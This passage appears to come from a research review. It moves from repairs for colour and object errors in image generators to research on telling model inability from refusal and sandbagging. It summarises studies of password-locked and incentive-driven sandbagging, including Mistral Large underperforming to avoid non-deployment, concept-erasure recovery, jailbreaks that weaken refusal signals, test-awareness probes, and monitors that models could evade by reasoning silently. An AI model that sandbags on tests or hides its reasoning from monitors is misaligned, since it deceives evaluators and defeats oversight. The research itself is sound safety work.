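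The best time to detect an omission differed from the best time to correct it. The probes detected omissions most accurately in the middle of denoising, but intervening in only the first five steps raised two-object accuracy from 0.81 or 0.82 to 0.88. When Baek and colleagues extended the intervention to attribute words, FLUX's shape score rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but its colour score rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. The main side effect is that the model sometimes draws too many copies of an object.

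### What each repair costs and gains

The scores in this table come from different tests, so they show the size of each improvement but don't rank the methods:

| Method | Where it acts | Cost | Gain | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCLP | Text encoder's output | Training one linear map | Colour 0.377 to 0.538 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.816 to 0.821 in Stable Diffusion 3 | Slightly worse image quality |
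| ORCA | A middle block, during training | A full training run, nothing extra per image | Colours on the right objects 2.3% to 6.8% | Untested on large pretrained models |
| TIE | Text encoder's output | About 21% more time per image in SDXL | Colour 0.594 to 0.700 in SDXL, 0.784 to 0.794 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Spatial score slightly lower in the newer model |
| ToRA | Text vectors before every block | No training, a calculation at every block and step | Unusual properties 49.4 to 89.8 in Stable Diffusion 3 | Worse on ordinary colours in FLUX.1-dev |
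| Attend-and-Excite | Developing image, through attention maps | Over six times the time per image in SDXL | Most choices in a user study of Stable Diffusion, no colour gain in SDXL | Less realistic pictures |
| SynGen | Developing image, through attention maps | Over twice the time per image in SDXL | Attributes on the right object 59% to 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, no colour gain in SDXL | Blur if applied for too long |
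| Omission correction | Text keys in 300 attention heads | Labelled images to find the direction | Two objects present 0.81 to 0.92, colour 0.79 to 0.80 in FLUX.1-dev | Extra copies of objects |

Colour gains are smaller in the newer models, which already score about 0.8 on the colour test. Most of the test's prompts pair two coloured objects, so the usual error is mixing up their colours. The newer models gain more on crowded prompts and rare combinations.

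### When "a blue pizza" comes out red

A prompt for a single blue pizza has no second object that could take the colour. The requested blue competes with the model's learned association of pizza with tomato and cheese, so evidence from rare prompts is more relevant than evidence from prompts with pairs of coloured objects. Attend-and-Excite can do little because the pizza already appears in the image. Written reasoning before drawing is also unlikely to help because the prompt already names the colour.

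The sequence below starts with the tests that need the fewest resources. The tests come from published experiments, but none of those experiments evaluated the whole sequence.

1. Generate "a blue pizza" from about twenty noise seeds, then "a pizza", "a green pizza" and "a blue plate" from the same seeds. If some of the blue pizzas are blue, the model can already follow the prompt, and choosing the best image or raising the guidance strength may be enough. If the plate isn't blue either, the model has a general problem with the colour word, and pizza is not the cause. If "a blue pizza" and "a pizza" give nearly identical pictures, stronger guidance is unlikely to help.

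2. Look for blue elsewhere in the picture. A blue plate or background shows that the colour reached the image but not the pizza. This favours SynGen in older Stable Diffusion models. Simply boosting attention to "blue" is a poor choice here, because it could tint the background further.

3. If there is no blue anywhere, try an edit that needs no training. ToRA suits joint-attention models such as FLUX.1-dev, and TIE suits models that rely on CLIP, such as SDXL. If the pizza turns blue, the generator can draw it and the original text vectors probably contained the colour in too weak a form. The edit is then a reasonable repair. Because ToRA can harm ordinary colours, it may be best to apply it only to unusual prompts. The stress score could select them, though Wu and Summa haven't validated it for this purpose.

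4. If the edits fail, freeze the generator and search for better text vectors, as Zarei and colleagues did. This requires example images, which could be recoloured photographs of pizzas. Test the result with new seeds and a new setting, in case the vectors have only memorised the examples. If the pizza is now blue, the generator is capable and the repair belongs on the text side.

5. To choose between text-side repairs, train a linear map like WiCLP on other objects and colours, then try it on the original prompt. If it works, the encoder had kept the colour, and the map is itself the repair. If only the search for this one prompt worked, replacing the encoder or using different layers of it becomes more attractive.

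6. If no text vectors produce a blue pizza, the generator probably needs more training. Fine-tuning on unusual colour combinations is the direct option for an existing model, and a loss like ORCA's is worth considering for a new one. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because better vectors may exist that the search didn't find.

Any repair that works needs separate checks on the pizza and the background, using an object mask from a different model. The prompt "a red pizza" should still produce a red pizza, and there should still be only one pizza.

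## Telling refusal and deliberate underperformance from inability

Repairing a prompt-following failure makes sense only when the system would comply if it could. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of a living politician and gets a picture of a stranger. The generator may never have learned the face, a separate program may have removed the name from the prompt, or the developers may have retrained the model so that the name no longer produces the face. In the last two cases, a better encoder or stronger guidance wouldn't address the cause.

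### Three causes of the same failure

Inability means a system can't produce the requested output with its current weights, however the user words the prompt. In an open refusal, the system declines and the user can see this. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a task or test, so the output looks like the result of inability.

Underperformance is "deliberate" here if the system has the ability and something in it lowers performance under particular conditions, such as during a test. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Ability alone doesn't make a failure deliberate. For example, Zarei and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could draw many difficult colour combinations when it received better text vectors, but its usual failure to draw them isn't deliberate.

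Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the definition into a measurable rule. To get language models that they knew were sandbagging, they trained some to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as sandbagging if the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions. The password couldn't contain any help with the task, so that a higher score would reflect an ability the model already had rather than the effect of a hint.

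Outside such experiments, nobody has a password. Investigators have to change the prompt, the internal activity or the weights, and some of these changes can teach a model as well as reveal what it could already do. The table lists the internal evidence that would support each cause:

| Cause | Supporting evidence inside the system | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | No neutral change to the system brings out the requested output | An ability that the tests failed to reach |
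| Open refusal | A refusal signal that changes the response when researchers change the signal | Refusal of a task that the model also couldn't do |
| Sandbagging | The model has what it needs for the right answer, and a state that depends on the situation lowers its performance | A weak model, or a capable one that fails to use its information |

Finding the right answer with a probe wouldn't establish sandbagging, because models often represent information that has too little influence on the output. A convincing experiment would replace the internal state that represents "this is a test" with the one that represents "this is ordinary use", and show that performance rises while the task stays the same. None of the studies in this section did this with a model that sandbagged without being prompted, trained or given an incentive to do so.

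### Where a modular image system could withhold

How developers train modular image generators suggests where withholding is likely to occur. This is an inference that none of these studies tested directly.

To withhold selectively, a component must detect a condition and must have learned to make the output worse when the condition holds. A frozen encoder such as CLIP or T5 isn't trained on feedback about the generated pictures. Its vectors may well encode that a prompt is violent, but its training never rewarded vectors that make violent pictures fail. The denoiser is trained to predict noise accurately, which doesn't favour withholding either. Leaving certain images out of the training data produces inability rather than withholding. Selective withholding is therefore more likely to come from a language model that screens or rewrites prompts, a filter on the pictures, or later training.

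One objection is that a frozen encoder may not have its original weights. A developer could withhold a face with an edit like the one Basu and colleagues made to CLIP, and the omission would then be the developer's choice. The argument therefore applies only to encoders that nobody has altered for this purpose.

Withholding can also happen outside both networks. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the developing picture at two points during denoising and corrects unwanted content without changing the model's parameters. An investigator who examined only the encoder and the generator would find the full ability and no sign of refusal, and so needs to know about every program that runs between the user's prompt and the final picture.

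### Erased, or only out of reach

Developers train image models further to stop them from producing particular styles, people or objects. This is usually called concept erasure, but the concept may still be in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possibilities. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the generator to the concept, although the generator could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the generator itself becomes unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input.

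The researchers used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the erased models first with ordinary prompts, then with an automated search for inputs that might bring the concept back. They also had the erased models finish pictures that the original model had begun. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column instead gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

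| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | After input search | Finishing a begun picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts, but their results differ under the search. With UCE and ESD-x, which change only the cross-attention layers, the concept came back in about two thirds of images or more. With gradient ascent, which trains the generator to make the concept less likely, the concept hardly ever came back. Gradient ascent comes closest to real inability, but it also damaged unrelated concepts the most. That damage can't explain the whole result, since the model still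 drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably and almost none of the erased ones.

A search can add information as well as uncover it, and a partly generated image already contains some of the original model's knowledge. Another of the team's tests is less open to this objection because it added only random noise, which contains no information about the concept, during denoising. The concept appeared in 31 per cent of images from ESD-x, 22 per cent from UCE and 3 per cent from gradient ascent. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the test several times and kept the image that best matched the concept.

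A further test, in which the models filled in a hidden part of a picture, is less useful because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part that had never been hidden. It detected the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of images for every method.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models drew in place of the erased concepts. As erasure became stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one substitute for each concept, while those erased with ESD-u or ESD-x drew varied pictures. A consistent substitute would make sense if the prompt still led to the same region of the model's knowledge and the generator drew the nearest thing it could from there. The team acknowledges that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

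The tests can prove that a concept remains in a model but not that it is gone. In some examples, random noise restored a concept after the input search had failed, even when the concept had been erased with gradient ascent or STEREO. A model that merely avoids a concept can still generate it but fails to under a specific condition. This fits the definition of deliberate non-compliance, although the developers made the choice and implemented it by altering the weights.

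### Recognising harm and refusing

A language model that screens prompts has to recognise a harmful request and then refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots represent harmfulness and refusal differently, and that researchers can read them most clearly at different tokens.

The team recorded internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's fixed tokens. They compared harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, and its mistakes, which were accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The mistakes are the most informative because the model's response doesn't match the harmfulness of the request.

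The model's states grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's response at the last prompt token. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted resembled other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the last prompt token. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Among the neighbouring positions that the team checked, only the last instruction token grouped requests by harmfulness. This fits the finding of Bigoulaeva and colleagues that language models tend to summarise an instruction at its final punctuation mark.

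The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the differences between groups. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, which doesn't show that they have different roles. The team therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes:

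| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's judgement in both cases. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" both times, even though that is the wrong answer for the bomb. The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal without changing its assessment of the request. In online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction's effect may be shallower than a true refusal.

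There is good evidence that the two signals are distinct and that each can change the output, but weaker evidence about where the model decides to refuse. Swapping the states at one of the two positions between a harmful and a harmless request would come closer to meeting the working definition than steering does.

The separation helps to explain some safety failures. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal nearly unchanged. The team used that signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate in Qwen2 on requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama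 Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

The harmfulness signal is only a partial safeguard. It varied more between categories of risk than the refusal signal did. *HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the model starts its answer, so a jailbroken model may not always recognise a harmful request. As a defence, it proposes fine-tuning a model to couple the two directions.

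These signals only partly distinguish refusal from inability. They can show that a model recognised a request as harmful and moved towards refusing it, but not that it could have complied, because a model can refuse to explain something it doesn't know.

### When the encoder is a chat model

Zhao's results complicate the argument about frozen encoders, because many recent image generators use a language model as their encoder. If developers trained that language model to refuse harmful requests, its vectors may carry a refusal signal as well as a description of the picture. Qwen-Image passes on five template tokens that follow the prompt, and Zhao's team could detect refusal at the end of the template.

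A refusal signal in the encoder would still have no effect unless the generator had learned to respond to it, and the generator's training gives it little reason to. Qwen-Image's pictures also hardly depend on what the five tokens contain when they leave the encoder. This suggests that little of the encoder's tendency to refuse would reach the picture, but that too is an inference. Comparing the tokens' effects on harmful and harmless prompts would test this more directly.

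The argument does not hold for a unified multimodal model, because the same weights can interpret the request, represent its harmfulness and generate the image, and developers can train all of these together. Training such a model to refuse in text could, in principle, also make some of its pictures worse without any visible refusal. This may not happen easily, since the pictures stayed almost the same when Wang, Chen and colleagues changed what unified models answered in text. But their experiment concerned ordinary facts, and the detection studies below tested only language models, so nobody in this body of work has looked for sandbagging in pictures.

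### Adding noise to reveal an ability

Random noise can't teach a model chemistry, so an improvement after adding noise suggests that the model had been performing below its ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, based a test on this idea. They added random numbers to the model's weights at 100 increasing strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

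$$\phi=\frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the model's score without noise and $m$ is the best score it reached. A normal model should stay close to 1, because noise mostly does damage. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability.

The researchers told some models to answer wrongly and used others that had learned to underperform without a password. The table shows a selection of the results:

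| Model | Test | How it came to underperform | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | Instruction | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General knowledge | Instruction | 1.026 | 1.564 |
| DeepSeek-7B | School mathematics | Password training | 1.000 | 5.000 |
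| Mistral Large | School mathematics | Incentive in its surroundings | 1.075 | 1.515 |

A small decision-tree classifier used the ratio to identify sandbagging in models outside its training data with 96.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for a linear classifier. Tice and colleagues argue that the improvement is distinctive enough to need no comparison with a normal model. But the lowest average ratio for a sandbagging model (1.178) is barely above the highest for a normal one (1.143), so a borderline result would be hard to interpret.

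The ratio can also rise without the model recovering any ability. Suppose a model follows an instruction to answer wrongly and scores 10 per cent on questions with four options. Noise that makes it guess would raise the score to 25 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. The improvement would still be evidence of some ability, since a model can score far below chance only if it can identify which answers to avoid, but it wouldn't measure how much the model can do. Guessing doesn't explain the results in school mathematics, where the model has to work out a number.

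Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to fail. Its instructions were to perform as well as possible, but the files it read included a note stating that developers wouldn't deploy a model that did too well at mathematics. It solved two thirds of 30 problems. Its written reasoning included references to the threshold in the note and the risk of answering correctly. Two versions of the model altered by adding noise solved all 30 problems and didn't mention the incentive.

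This sandbagging was uninstructed but not fully spontaneous, because the researchers supplied the incentive and made sure that the model read the note before every problem. They adapted the setting from work by Meinke and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 had also underperformed. Tice's team had only one case of uninstructed sandbagging, and it is unclear whether noise would work on underperformance that arose during ordinary training. On harder tasks, noise might destroy the ability before it disrupts the sandbagging.

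### An auditing game

Tests like this are easier when researchers know what they are looking for. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the conditions more realistic by setting two teams against each other. A red team prepared five language models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify which ones sandbagged without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless behaviors to test whether these would cause false alarms.

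In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours of work reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model sandbagged:

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
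| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment. Its one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck. The team suspected that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, but it was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, which it wasn't.

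Yew is the most relevant case for telling sandbagging from inability. It was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size. The team was 95 per cent confident that Yew was sandbagging, but it was simply unable to do better. The team ran out of time to train Yew in the second phase, and later analysis suggested that training it would probably have corrected the mistake.

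The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* counts ten methods in three groups:

- Methods that use only the model's outputs had very little success. Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.
- Methods that examine or disturb internal activity were more promising. Deception probes responded to one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also responded to harmless habits. Sparse autoencoders and noise added to the activations looked useful too, though the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew the answers.
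- Training was the most effective. A single correct worked example from the test itself restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tasks failed when a model sandbagged only on specific ones.

The same training sometimes improved benign models as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and the training is more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples from a test before relying on its score, even if they can't tell whether it sandbags. This requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and correct examples, which are hard to write for open-ended tasks. Evaluators also wouldn't learn whether the model had been sandbagging, so they could miss one that might be deceptive in other ways.

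The red team trained all of these models to underperform, so they had no need to reason about whether to fail, and there was no such reasoning to find. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did. It might also resist attempts to bring out its ability. The trained models' underperformance depended on a password, which may have made it easier to remove, so a single worked example may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model, and a game with five models can't establish how often any method fails.

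### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it sandbags, but a confession is poor evidence by itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to a range of models. The ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model falsely implied that it sandbagged in three of its answers, and the 8-billion-parameter one did so in six. The larger model said that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on tests, which was true of Cedar, the version the red team had made from it, but not of the ordinary model.

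*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries to make such reports more reliable by training a small add-on that makes a language model describe behaviours it acquired in fine-tuning. With the add-on, the two sandbagging models from the UK institute reported some kind of sandbagging more often than any model that didn't sandbag, but they didn't identify the specific behaviour. Such a report is therefore a reason to investigate a model further, but it doesn't show which of the model's scores are too low.

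### A detector that recognised the model

Detectors can also succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer rather than whether it is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on embeddings of honest and deceptive text, then used them to look for sandbagging. The probes caught 89 per cent of the sandbagging when the honest and sandbagged answers came from different models, but only 2 per cent when both came from the same model.

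The probes had learned to recognise which model had written the text. They could even distinguish text from two honest models. If every deceptive example comes from one model and every honest example from another, a detector can score well without detecting deception.

The researchers found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model believed to be safe rates how suspicious another model's answers look. Suspicion ratings correlated with correctness at −0.66, so wrong answers tended to look suspicious whatever their cause. Such a monitor confuses inability with sandbagging, much as the blue team did with Yew.

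An alternative method, which checks whether a model is consistent across contexts, caught 67 per cent of the sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest cases. It would be hard to rely on if sandbagging were rare. If 10 out of 1,000 cases were sandbagging, the method would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

These probes used embeddings of the text rather than the activity of the model that wrote it, so the collapse to 2 per cent doesn't apply directly to internal probes, but internal probes need the same controls. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing honest and sandbagged answers from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking that a detector finds no difference between two sets of honest answers.

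### Awareness of being tested

A model that underperforms only on tests has to distinguish them from real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could detect this distinction in Llama-3.3-70B. They computed directions from the differences between test and deployment contexts, using six sets of examples and all 80 layers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but they chose one that scored 0.816 for further experiments because it worked on more kinds of prompt. Random directions scored 0.517, and simple rules based on prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6.

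The probe therefore detects more than length or punctuation, but it may still respond to style. It often classified real users' mathematics questions as tests when they looked like benchmark questions. It classified between 37 and 100 per cent of the prompts as tests in each of four sets designed to study deception. If models can recognise these prompts as artificial, their responses may not show how they behave in real use.

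Nguyen's team also tested whether changing this awareness would stop a model from sandbagging. They instructed Llama to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. They then measured how much of the difference each intervention recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy after intervention}-15.6}{58.6-15.6}.$$

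Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5 per cent. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered at most 25 per cent, and adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

The result for the autoencoder features is weaker than it looks. A recovery of 25 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of about 26 per cent, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent, or 25 per cent accuracy. These interventions may only have disrupted the model's avoidance of the right answers. The suffix did bring back knowledge, since it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent.

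As with colours and pianos, the researchers could read the signal in a place where changing it had little effect. This doesn't settle whether awareness of a test causes sandbagging. The researchers had told the model to underperform, so it may not have needed to recognise a test by itself. The suffix may also have worked as a competing instruction rather than by changing how the model represented its situation. To test the causal link, researchers would need to change the internal signal, while keeping the prompt the same, in a model that underperforms only when it detects a test.

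### Monitors in use

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026 to monitor real conversations. After each response, the system asks Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused.

On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another automated classifier, which can also be wrong. The assessment is meant to find misuse by users. It makes open refusals easy to count, but the method offers little protection against sandbagging, because a model that concealed its underperformance in an answer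 might also conceal it in the assessment.

Monitors that read written reasoning are limited in a different way, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written discussion of the kind that exposed Mistral Large's motive may therefore be harder to find in newer models.

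This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more emphasis on monitoring internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that translates this activity into text. One language model turns an activation vector into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to retain information about the vector.

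Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Unlike a probe for test awareness, the method doesn't require an investigator to choose the concept in advance. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so a fluent description can be wrong, and the team checked its findings with other methods.

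According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
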